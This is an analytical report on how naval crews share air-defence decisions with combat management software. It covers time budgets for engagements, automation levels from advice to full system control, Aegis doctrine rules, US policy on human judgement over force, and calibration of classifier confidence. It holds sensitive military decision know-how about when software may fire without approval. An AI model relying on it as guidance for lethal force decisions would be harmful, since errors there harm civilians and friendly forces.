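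The check delays firing much less if somebody starts it early. The missile reaches 16 kilometres about 47 seconds after the radar first detects it. Forming the track takes 12 seconds, making the check 20 and getting permission 15, for a total of 47. The crew can therefore make the check and keep both shots only if they start it the moment the track appears. If they start it when the proposal reaches the TAO, they will probably lose the second shot.

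The TAO can save more time by giving a conditional order while the check is still running. If the threshold for firing is low, a suitable order is "Fire at 16 kilometres unless the carrier says it's ours." With a high threshold, the order should be to hold fire unless somebody confirms that the track is hostile. If the carrier never answers, only the first order leads to a launch.

### Advice before or after the operator's own view

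If the proposal is already on the screen when the officer first looks at the track, the officer is likely to start from the proposal and look for data that support it. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) call this backward reasoning in *Beyond Recommendations*. In the research they review, showing advice only after people had made a first decision reduced overreliance on it, as did making people wait for it. But people disliked both methods, and the software gave them no help while they were deciding.

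Zhang and colleagues tried another approach with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport to divert to after something went wrong on a flight. One version of the software did nothing until the emergency, then recommended up to three airports. Another gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, such as a wet runway. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI. The highlighting helped pilots think beyond the limits of the software, and they accepted it better than recommendations. Pilots decided faster when they had both. Their comments suggested that they wanted help gathering information quickly more than a recommendation.

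Deciding on a diversion is slower than deciding on a missile engagement, and no enemy is trying to disguise the airports. The result still suggests a way around the choice between early and late advice. If the display has shown the evidence on a track since the track appeared, the officer can have a view by the time the proposal arrives. The TAO could also say "hostile", "friendly" or "not sure" aloud before looking at the proposal. That takes a few seconds, which the TAO would have against the 300-metre-a-second missile but not against the faster one. The West Point experiment can't show how much answering first would help, because all the cadets gave their own answer before they saw any advice.

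There is less evidence on whether the software should show one proposal or several. The pilots' software could mark up to three airports, but the study did not compare that with marking one. A single proposal is quicker to read. A ranked list shows how close the alternatives are, which can matter more than their order. If the best option leaves an expected surviving value of 2.1 and the next leaves 2.2 but uses one missile fewer, many captains would take the second. But a list of three weapons can mislead because it leaves out the option of holding fire. The list should include that option, and perhaps the most useful check to make next. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical example of suggesting such checks, in which researchers redesigned a sepsis diagnosis tool to suggest lab tests that would reduce doctors' uncertainty.

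### The rubber-stamp argument

Critics of automated weapons often argue that an officer with seconds to decide will approve whatever the machine proposes. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) make a version of this argument in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. They argue that each success builds trust and each gain in speed leaves less time for reflection, so the human becomes a supervisor and finally a "killswitch operator" watching a system that is always on. They think this is inevitable unless a treaty prevents it. They also point out that designers cannot foresee every situation in which a weapon will operate. If so, operators will have less time to use their own knowledge of the situation when it is most needed.

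Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, also argues that decisions are less reliable when people have less time to make them, and attributes seven listed cases of civilian harm to automation or AI. The list does not include how long anyone had to decide, so it cannot show that haste caused the harm.

Experiments partly support the argument. In Daly's study, busy people accepted far more of a suspect system's recommendations than less busy people did, but still no more than a third. Horowitz and Kahn gave people 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, and most kept their own answer whatever the advice was. Neither study measured how approval changes as the remaining time falls from a minute to a few seconds.

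A high approval rate would not show whether an officer is using judgement or approving proposals automatically. If 98 of 100 proposals are right, an officer who approves everything has a rate of 100%, and one who approves all but the two wrong ones has a rate of 98%. They differ only in how they treat the wrong proposals. An officer who approves 98% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones is using judgement, even if they decide quickly.

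With two seconds left, an officer cannot check the altitude, the IFF reply or the source of a second report. Approval at that point adds little unless the officer already knows something relevant, such as that the ship's own helicopter is returning on that bearing. Someone made the real decision earlier, by choosing which contacts the ship would fire at. With 40 seconds left, or perhaps ten minutes for a distant aircraft, the officer has time for real checks, and lack of time does not excuse making none.

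People can also approve an engagement too quickly without a system recommending it. According to public accounts, people aboard the Gettysburg concluded within about a minute that two jets were missiles. Removing engagement proposals from the screen would not have given them more time.

### The Startle and Sycoiea trial

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested two AI aids on the destroyer Dragon and the frigate Lancaster during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway. Startle, software made by Roke, watches for contacts behaving oddly or suspiciously and alerts the operator, according to *The Science Inside 2021* (2021) from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Sycoiea, made by CGI, ranks the threats and recommends a weapon. The crews used both against a live supersonic missile.

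The main published evidence of a benefit is the opinion of Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of the Lancaster, who said in the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) that he had identified missile threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* says that the AI detects threats earlier and speeds up engagements, but does not say by how much. Before the trial, Roke had listed less operator fatigue among Startle's benefits, but neither official account reports measuring fatigue.

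The two accounts also give no figures for false alarms, missed threats or wrong weapon recommendations. They don't report how often operators accepted the advice, or whether they accepted good advice more often than bad. Some of this would have been hard to learn in a missile-defence exercise, where crews expect missiles and a fast inbound contact is almost certain to be the target before the software assesses it. The trial could test the tools' speed, but it was a weak test of whether they would help a crew avoid firing on an airliner.

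Speed alone would still be useful. If Sycoiea saved ten seconds, a crew could use them for half of the 20-second check described above, or fire ten seconds sooner. Firing sooner would make the ship safer from missiles but would not protect a misidentified aircraft.

### What followed the trial

Dstl next put Sycoiea into a simulated operations room as part of the Intelligent Ship project, alongside AI tools for navigation, planning, engineering and damage control. According to *Intelligent Ship Phase 2 Summary Information to Support Phase 3 Proposals* (Cooke and Tate, 2023), Sycoiea generates courses of action that the operator can accept or veto, depending on the automation mode, and it now covers surface and submarine threats as well as aircraft.

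The final evaluation of this phase compared two arrangements in five runs. In one, each tool advised its own operator, and people carried information between the tools. In the other, the tools exchanged information directly. A small group of experienced naval officers filled in questionnaires on workload, situational awareness and trust. Tate, Purvis and colleagues report in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* that the officers felt less rushed when the tools were connected, particularly in air defence and damage control. But connecting the tools seemed to lower the officers' trust, and it lowered their situational awareness in the planning, transit and probing parts of the mission.

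Cooke and Tate call these results only "indicative". The study had few officers, who had little training on the tools and did not swap roles. They also did the connected runs first, so the lower awareness may partly reflect inexperience. Practice is less likely to explain the reduced sense of hurry, since it should have made the later, unconnected runs feel easier. The study did not measure whether the officers accepted the right proposals and vetoed the wrong ones.

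The evaluation did not compare the new tools with a present-day operations room either. Tate and colleagues explain that the comparison would not have been useful because current crews were well practised with their own systems and the new tools were still immature. That is a fair reason for an early experiment, but the lack of a comparison leaves open whether Sycoiea improves engagement decisions.

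The project's third phase concentrated on air defence. The UK government's *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* called for simulation trials with operators to evaluate the system, including its ability to build trust. Tate and Cooke, in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, describe a new team structure and several ways for software to settle conflicts between tools that propose different courses of action. A disagreement between two tools is a good reason to check again, but an officer who sees only the winning proposal will not know about it. Tate and Cooke give no trust scores for this phase and say that the experiments had not yet used realistic data. According to a UK government case study, the Royal Navy's new electronic-warfare system has an open design so that the navy can test new threat-evaluation and weapon-assignment algorithms early.

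Tate and Cooke also found that operators' trust and awareness suffered when they could not tell whether a tool was still calculating or had no course of action to offer. If the crew has 40 seconds, waiting ten seconds for a proposal that never comes uses a quarter of that time. The display should distinguish "still calculating" from "no proposal", and the crew should agree beforehand on the range at which they will stop waiting and decide without a proposal.

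## Deciding how much the system may do without asking

Letting the combat management system act before anyone approves is the quickest way to save seconds in an engagement, but the system may then use a weapon based on a mistaken track, label or ranking that nobody has checked. A captain can let the system act alone on some tasks and some kinds of track, and have it wait for a person on the rest.

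### Four levels of automation

De Greef and Arciszewski describe a design from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, with four levels of automation.

| Level | What the software does | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Keeps its own assessment ready for the operator to look up | The operator's assessment stands |
| Consent | Also alerts the operator when the two assessments differ | The operator's assessment stands |
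| Veto | Acts on its own assessment and tells the operator, who can intervene | The software's action goes ahead |
| System | Takes over the task entirely | The software's action goes ahead |

The biggest change comes between the consent and veto levels, because the risk from a distracted operator shifts from leaving a threat unanswered to letting the ship fire on an airliner.

The design divides the work between the software and the operator by type of track as well as by task. For example, the software might identify airliners in air lanes on its own, identify small boats with the operator's consent, and only advise on engagements. If there are 34 tracks and the software identifies 20 routine ones on its own, the operator has 14 left to work on.

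*Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft, 2009) warns that information can overwhelm operators in busy periods, but that in quiet ones they may not learn enough about the situation to step in later. Adaptive automation tries to avoid both problems by moving work between the operator and the software as the load changes, rather than always handing over as many tracks as possible.

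### Two assessments of every track

The software can issue these alerts because it keeps its own assessment of every track, even one an operator is already working on. De Greef and Arciszewski say that a significant difference between the software's assessment and the operator's usually means new information has come in and the operator's is out of date. For example, an aircraft that the operator labelled neutral ten minutes ago may since have left its air lane.

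Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the software gets 95 of 100 labels right and an operator working alone gets 90. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible labels, they will disagree on about 14 tracks, which will include 4.5 of the software's five errors on average. Finding that many errors is worth checking 14 alerts. But if half of the software's errors come from a sensor fault that misleads the operator in the same way, the alerts can reveal at most half of the software's errors.

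The comparison also depends on the operator forming their own view. An operator who accepts the software's labels without checking them will never disagree with it. The software has the most authority over tracks it handles at the veto or system level, but there may be no second assessment of those tracks, so the comparison offers the least protection there.

### When the software takes over more work

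De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two reasons for the software to step in. One is that the operator has missed something urgent, such as a missile that nobody has engaged by the time it reaches a set distance. The software then deals with that track only. The set distance determines how long the operator has to object. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the last useful moment to decide is when it is 10 kilometres away, a trigger at 12 kilometres gives the operator less than seven seconds.

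The other reason for the software to take over is that the operator has too much to do. It then handles the tracks that least need the operator's attention, and hands them back when the workload drops. Operators can't be relied on to ask for this help, because an overloaded person will probably neglect to ask. Physical signs of strain appear late, and may only mean that someone is working hard and coping. The Dutch design therefore uses the number of disagreements, the operator's response times, the number of tracks, and how many of them are unknown, suspect or hostile to detect overload.

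Counting disagreements could give the software more authority just when it is least reliable, because the design treats a rise in disagreements as a sign that the operator is struggling. This could happen if jamming caused the software to mislabel ten tracks and an alert operator disagreed with it on all ten. The other measures may not prevent this, since ten disputed tracks would slow any operator down. A simple safeguard would be to hand over only tracks on which the operator and the software agree.

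### The trial with Dutch naval officers

Before testing the design on naval personnel, the researchers checked whether the number of tracks is a fair guide to workload. Eighteen students handled scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 showed hostile behavior. The students rated their workload clearly higher at each step.

The main trial used four warfare officers and four warfare officer assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each worked alone at a simulated combat management system, building the tactical picture, defending the ship, steering it and directing a helicopter. The scenarios lasted about 20 minutes. Two involved traditional air and surface warfare, and two involved smugglers and a possible terrorist attack.

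Performance was clearly better with adaptive automation than without it. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an overall efficiency gain of 60%, and 65% in the more complicated asymmetric scenarios. It reports no negative side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski add that participants' ratings of workload and trust did not differ between the two modes.

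These are large gains in efficiency, but a crew that processes tracks faster could still identify the wrong one as hostile. The trial compared adaptive automation with a non-adaptive mode, so it does not show whether the adapting helped or whether the same amount of automation, left on throughout, would have worked as well. With only eight participants, it could easily have missed a modest change in trust. Each participant also worked alone on tasks that a team handles on a real ship.

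In the runs without adaptive automation, the smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks, slower responses and more unanswered alerts than the warfare scenarios, but the participants did not rate their workload any higher. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept the work manageable by watching a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something outside it. One participant admitted that the rating should have been the maximum for much of the time, because the work was not getting done. A supervisor who asks whether a console operator is coping should therefore also look at how many tracks are waiting.

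The warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than the assistants did, mainly in the smuggling scenarios. They seem to have concentrated on the difficult contacts and left the easy ones for an assistant, though they had no assistant in this trial. If so, software that treats every unanswered alert as a sign of overload would wrongly classify them as overloaded.

### The Australian submarine experiments

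Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments to test whether people can go back to doing a simulated submarine task by hand when the automation stops or fails. Participants track nearby vessels, classify them and mark where each will come closest to the submarine.

*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) tested automation that gathered and analysed information but made no decisions. When it was always on, participants performed better and had less work than with no automation, but they had poorer situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was around them and what it was about to do. When participants could switch it on and off, the benefits were smaller and awareness was still poorer. When it switched on and off with the task load, it neither improved performance nor reduced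 workload, and awareness was again poorer.

That last result conflicts with the Dutch one. The Dutch software responded mainly to signs that the person was falling behind, whereas the Australian automation responded to the load. The Dutch participants were also experienced naval personnel, and their system could take over whole tracks. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so a navy should not assume that adaptive automation will help just because one design did.

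In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2020) tested undergraduates with two kinds of automation, one that only helped with information and one that recommended decisions. Recommendations improved performance and reduced workload more than the information aid did, with no further loss of awareness. Participants could still do the work by hand after the automation was unexpectedly withdrawn, and they coped when it gave wrong advice.

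In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2021), the same group compared recommended actions with automatic ones. Automatic action reduced workload and did not harm situation awareness or later manual work. But when the software began to classify vessels wrongly, participants using automatic action were less likely to notice than those who received recommendations. Just after the failure, they also classified vessels less accurately themselves than people who had never had automation.

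The experiments agree that people could do the task by hand, but differ on how well people recovered when the automation failed. This is probably because people have to notice an unannounced failure before they can take over the work, and they have less reason to look at each vessel when the software acts alone than when they must act on each recommendation themselves. People who know that the automation is off only have to do the work. The experiments were also too short for skills to fade, which is a separate problem for crews who rely on automation for months.

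This suggests that on a warship, an obvious failure is less dangerous than one the crew doesn't notice. If software that identifies tracks loses a sensor it needs, it should alert the operator and stop identifying them rather than continue less accurately.

### Operators on standby

Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, argue that warships should avoid arrangements in which automation does a job and a person stands by to take over. They contrast warships with self-driving cars, which can warn the driver before they reach the end of the roads they can handle, or pull over if the driver is not ready. A warship that has just taken battle damage can do neither. The operator would have to take over a situation too complicated for the automation, without having followed it and perhaps without recent practice.

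Their argument is based on reasoning and on experience with cars, and the Australian results support only part of it. Participants could still do the work, but those with automatic action were slower to notice when they needed to step in. Frizell and Weir make an exception for short tasks in which the person stays engaged, such as parking. By that reasoning, the veto level is easier to defend for three minutes of a missile attack, when everyone is watching the same tracks, than for an eight-hour watch.

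*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), more recent work from TNO, also favours mixing levels of automation. Two naval experts tried interfaces for controlling uncrewed boats at two levels, and two more tried a mixed version. The experts preferred different levels for different steps. In the mixed version, the software gathers and interprets information and carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, but a person approves anything that could escalate a confrontation. Crews choose the settings before the mission and can lock some so that nobody can switch them to autonomous during it. Only four experts took part, and the researchers warn that people may lose track of which mode is active.

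In this design's "human-approved" mode, the software acts once a person approves or a visible countdown runs out. If the operator is too busy to respond, the software proceeds anyway, so the mode is really a form of veto. Anyone evaluating a system described as requiring human approval should check what it does when the operator doesn't respond.

### How Aegis crews set automatic responses

According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the US military began adding automatic air defence functions to larger weapon systems soon after the Second World War, prompted first by the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945.

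The U.S. Navy describes a computer-based "command and decision" element as the core of Aegis. Crews can give it rules, called doctrine, that determine what the system does with a track that meets certain conditions. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' manuals, requires a volume that helps crews develop this doctrine and describes what the combat system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes modes that range from human decisions at each step to automatic firing at any track that fits the active doctrine. The crew can stop launches with a physical switch.

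When the system fires under a rule that somebody wrote before the fight, the officer on watch no longer judges each shot, so the crew has to trust the rule. Under a hypothetical rule, the system might engage any track that is heading for the ship below 200 feet, faster than 450 knots and within 12 miles, unless it gives a friendly IFF reply.

A crew can test much of this by running the rule against recorded traffic and counting how many friendly and civil tracks the system would have fired on. But a small test can be falsely reassuring. If none of 3,000 harmless tracks fits the rule, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of tracks). A ship that sees 500 harmless tracks a day could then fire on one every two days. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, the crew would need about 30,000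 harmless tracks without a match, or 60 days of traffic.

Even a well-tested rule depends on the data it receives. The lead jet that the Gettysburg shot down was flying at 300 knots and had descended to 2,000 feet, so the invented rule would not have fired on it. But the cruiser's IFF was failing several times a day, so the exception for friendly replies would have given little protection to a jet flying low and fast. The watch should therefore know which sensors each active rule depends on, and switch the rule off or narrow it when one of them fails.

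The rules also have to suit the ship's current situation. Someone has to be responsible for reviewing the active rules when the ship moves inshore or a raid ends, because the screen may not show that they have become unsuitable.

### A saturation attack and a crowded strait

A saturation attack sends more missiles at a ship than its defenders can deal with one by one. Suppose 12 missiles arrive together, the crew has 40 seconds, and approving each engagement takes five seconds, so the crew can approve only eight. If the ship fires one interceptor at each of those eight, with a 70% chance of a hit, an average of 6.4 missiles will get through (2.4 that the interceptors miss and four that nobody engaged). If the system engages all 12 automatically, an average of 3.6 will get through.

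An officer can get this benefit without full automation by approving the whole group with one order, "engage all twelve". This takes five seconds, and the officer still makes a decision. It works if the missiles appear together, but the order needs clear limits, or it may also cover a friendly aircraft that appears half a minute later.

In a crowded strait in peacetime, the same automatic rule would be a bad idea. Suppose the ship detects 500 harmless tracks a day, one in 10,000 of them fits the rule by accident, and a real attack with one missile comes once in 1,000 days. Over that period, the system would fire at 50 harmless tracks and one missile. Only about 2% of its targets would be hostile, well below even the permissive 10% threshold for firing discussed earlier. In the saturation attack, if one friendly jet also fitted the rule, 12 of 13 targets, or about 92%, would be hostile, which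 is above even the demanding 90% threshold.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, such as the open ocean, but not in close combat on land. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, once authorised fire that wounded two fellow Rangers, although the reports he had received all agreed. A strait full of airliners and fishing boats has much of the clutter that worries him, so officers should consider the traffic around the ship, not just whether it is at sea.

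For these two cases, a reasonable set of levels might be:

| Task | Saturation attack, open ocean | Crowded strait, peacetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining reports into tracks | System | System |
| Identifying tracks | Veto for apparent missiles, consent for the rest | Consent |
| Ranking threats | System | Consent |
| Engaging tracks that fit a narrow missile rule | Veto | Consent |
| Engaging anything else | Advice | Advice |

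The fourth row is the hardest to settle for the strait. The Stark was not at war when two missiles hit it, and a crew that has to approve every shot may be too late against a fast missile. The captain could allow the veto level in the strait for a limited time after a specific warning, with criteria so narrow that hardly any airliner or boat could meet them.

A ship may have to defend against missiles while friendly aircraft are flying nearby. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the crew had spent hours under missile and drone attack, and friendly jets were returning to the carrier. A single level of automation for the whole sky would have been wrong. The crew would have needed automatic defence in the directions from which missiles were likely, human approval along the jets' return route, and a fixed time for the automatic setting to end.

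### Rules on human judgement over force

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. It allows autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them, and operator-supervised ones, which a person can stop. Engagement at the veto level of the Dutch scheme would roughly match the operator-supervised kind.

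Senior officials must normally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or saturation attacks, provided they target objects and not people. An automatic missile defence like the one described above could therefore avoid this review, but it would still require appropriate human judgement.

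CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. On 16 September, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

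CSIS, another Washington think tank, wants the update to cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill, not just the drone or missile it directs. That could bring a combat management system's threat ranking under the directive even if a person still approves each engagement. There is a good case for this because a wrong ranking can lead to a wrong shot, but such a broad definition could also cover a lot of ordinary software. Just Security would tighten the existing definitions rather than overhaul the directive, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

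Congress may put part of the rule into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require appropriate human judgement and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A written rule does not guarantee compliance, as a congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

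None of these texts settles how much judgement is enough when there are only seconds to decide. At the September hearing that Oliverio covered, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, argued that, besides a system's degree of autonomy, people should consider whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. By those tests, a fixed Aegis rule that the crew has checked against recorded traffic may deserve more authority than a learned model that only gives advice.

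Allied navies work under differently worded policies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American one. Captains from two navies defending the same convoy could therefore set different levels of automation for the same threat, and they need to find this out before they rely on each other.

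No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of them. The general laws of war apply, including the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. Governments have discussed new rules in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but disagree about whether they should be binding.

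## Making the system's stated confidence match its record

Some software attaches a number to its output, such as "hostile, 80%". Officers could compare that number with their threshold for firing, or let the system act alone above a set value, but only if the number is a true probability. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the record, so that about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence prove right. Suppliers can often achieve calibration in conditions like the ones they tested in, but it is much harder to maintain when the ship moves to other waters or an enemy tries to mislead its sensors.

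### Calibration, accuracy and separation

Calibration differs from accuracy, the share of labels that are right, and from the ability to separate hostile tracks from harmless ones. Suppose one track in 100 is hostile, and the software gives every track a 1% chance of being hostile. The software is perfectly calibrated, and it is 99% accurate if it labels every track harmless, but it is useless for finding the hostile one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) calls the missing ability "resolution".

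Software can separate hostile tracks from harmless ones well and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every hostile track a 40% chance of being hostile and every harmless one 30%, the hostile tracks are always at the top of the list, but both numbers are wrong. An officer needs the ranking to decide which track to examine, and calibrated percentages to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

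### A reliability table and a Brier score

To check calibration, an analyst groups past outputs by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. This invented example covers 50 tracks, 15 of them hostile.

| Stated probability of being hostile | Tracks | Proved hostile | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
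| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The software is well calibrated at 10% and 30% but overconfident above that. Of the tracks it rates as 90% likely to be threats, four in ten are harmless.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, reduces the whole record to one number:

(1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of tracks, cᵢ is the stated probability that track i is hostile, and yᵢ is 1 if it proved hostile and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. At a stated 90%, each hostile track adds 0.01 to the sum and each harmless one adds 0.81, so the bottom row adds 3.3. The other rows add 1.8, 2.1 and 2.8, for a total of 10 and a score of 10/50 = 0.20.

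That is a poor result, because giving every track a 30% chance of being hostile would score 0.21. Lane's method of splitting the score shows that the software lowers it by 0.036 from that baseline by separating hostile tracks from the rest, but raises it by 0.026 through poor calibration. Correcting the stated probabilities would therefore improve the score to about 0.17. Any further improvement would require software that separates the tracks better.

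With so few tracks, some of the mismatch may be chance. If six of ten tracks rated 90% likely to be hostile prove hostile, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the 90% rating is probably too high. But if four of ten tracks rated 60% prove hostile, the range is 12% to 74%, which includes the stated 60%. Estimating a share of about 60% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 tracks with that rating.

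### Adjusting the scores afterwards

An analyst can correct the stated probabilities without changing the model. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use a formula that is simplest to write in odds:

new odds = δ × (old odds)^γ

A γ below 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a δ below 1 lowers them all. The analyst chooses the values that best fit the recorded outcomes, then checks the result on other tracks.

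For the invented table, setting both to 0.5 works well. A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The square root of 9 is 3, and halving that gives new odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The other stated probabilities become 38%, 25% and 14%, which are close to the observed shares. Real corrections can be larger. For a neural network that sorted everyday pictures into vehicles and animals, the values that Franck and colleagues fitted turn a raw score of 99% into about 66%.

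The most common method, temperature scaling, is simpler. With two possible labels, it amounts to the same formula with δ fixed at 1. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve to the record without assuming a formula. Both can work well in familiar conditions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that temperature scaling cut the average gap between one image classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6.

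### The same alarm in different waters

Whether a detector's alarm is probably right can depend on which sea the ship is in. Suppose the detector flags 98% of hostile tracks and 2% of the rest, and the ship is holding 200 tracks.

| | 2 of 200 tracks hostile | 20 of 200 tracks hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile tracks flagged, on average | 1.96 | 19.6 |
| Harmless tracks flagged, on average | 3.96 | 3.6 |
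| Share of alarms that are right | 33% | 84% |

The detector is 98% accurate in both cases. But when only two tracks are hostile, there are 99 harmless tracks for each hostile one, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. The same alarm therefore deserves much less trust in a peaceful strait than during a raid.

If the supplier calibrated the software on data in which 20 of every 200 tracks were hostile, the software will show 84% for each alarm, even in waters where only 2 of every 200 are hostile and the right figure is 33%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes how Bayes' rule can correct for such a change. The odds that a track is hostile before any alarm fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. The odds after an alarm must fall by the same factor, from about 5.4:1 to about 0.49:1, or 33%.

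The correction requires an estimate of how many tracks are hostile, which a crew rarely knows. If they know only that between one and five of the 200 tracks are hostile, the chance that an alarm is right is between 20% and 56%. The correction also assumes that harmless tracks look the same as they did in the supplier's data. If the local fishing boats set off the detector 5% of the time instead of 2%, the chance that an alarm is right falls from 33% to 17%.

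### Why the record is hard to build at sea

A navy can record thousands of harmless tracks in a month and go years without a confirmed attack. The rows of a reliability table that matter most for decisions to fire therefore take the longest to accumulate cases of real attackers.

Developers often make up for missing data with simulations. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that software for recognising targets in radar images needs thousands of labelled examples for training, but that models trained on simulated images do not work well on real ones. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, add that nobody knows beforehand which targets will turn up. A system's stated confidence may therefore match its record in a simulator but not at sea.

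A typical classifier divides a total probability of 100% among the types of object it was trained to recognise, so it has to give a new kind of drone one of the old labels, sometimes with high confidence. According to the Pentagon's September 2026 request for missile-defence software, which Peck reported, existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current".

An enemy can also make an attacker look like ordinary traffic. Calibration on past traffic gives little protection against this, because the software may have correctly learned that such tracks are nearly always harmless.

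### Confidence under changed conditions

One of the published tests closest to a warship's situation used a radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained eight neural-network detectors, each on part of a 65-second recording, and tested each on 70 other recordings. The sea ranged from fairly calm to rough.

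The detectors did not stay calibrated, so their average confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Estimates of the error rate based on average confidence were wrong by about 32 percentage points, on a measure that gives mild and severe failures equal weight. The estimates were usually too optimistic and were worst when the detector was making the most errors, so an operator watching only the confidence would have had little warning.

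Adjusting confidence scores before conditions change may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and found that temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left calibration error essentially the same under changed conditions. Hekler and colleagues found that it can make calibration worse. The newer models they tested were underconfident on ordinary pictures. Corrupting the pictures reduced accuracy more than confidence, which partly cancelled the underconfidence. Because temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, one model's confidence ended up 3.4 percentage points further from its accuracy than with no adjustment.

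Some methods are more robust to changed conditions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, such as reading X-rays and identifying animals. Combining several models into an ensemble improved calibration under changed conditions. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the data used for calibration also helped. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. A ship's crew would see the worse calibration in everyday traffic and might see the improvement only when an enemy starts jamming.

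*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows mathematically that changed conditions do not always spoil calibration. A crew entering new waters should therefore treat the system's stated confidence as untested rather than wrong.

None of these studies used tracks recorded by a warship. The targets at Yantai were buoys, passing cargo ships and one simulated target. The results are good evidence that a system's stated confidence can be badly wrong when sea conditions change, but they do not show how large the error would be in a combat management system, which can also use IFF replies, data links and the history of each track.

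### Testing by condition

The simplest remedy is to build a separate reliability table for each kind of condition. Suppose the software gives 80% confidence to 200 labels and 160 prove right, so its confidence matches its overall record. If 90 of 100 labels were right in the open ocean and 70 of 100 near the coast, the software is underconfident in the open ocean and overconfident near the coast. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) similarly found patterns in the results for each condition that an overall figure hid.

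*Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) offers a model for such tests. Its benchmark for software that recognises types of underwater signal has separate tests for more noise, unfamiliar surroundings, unfamiliar signal settings, and the step from simulation to sea trials. If a navy ran only the last test and the software failed, it would not know which change had caused the failure.

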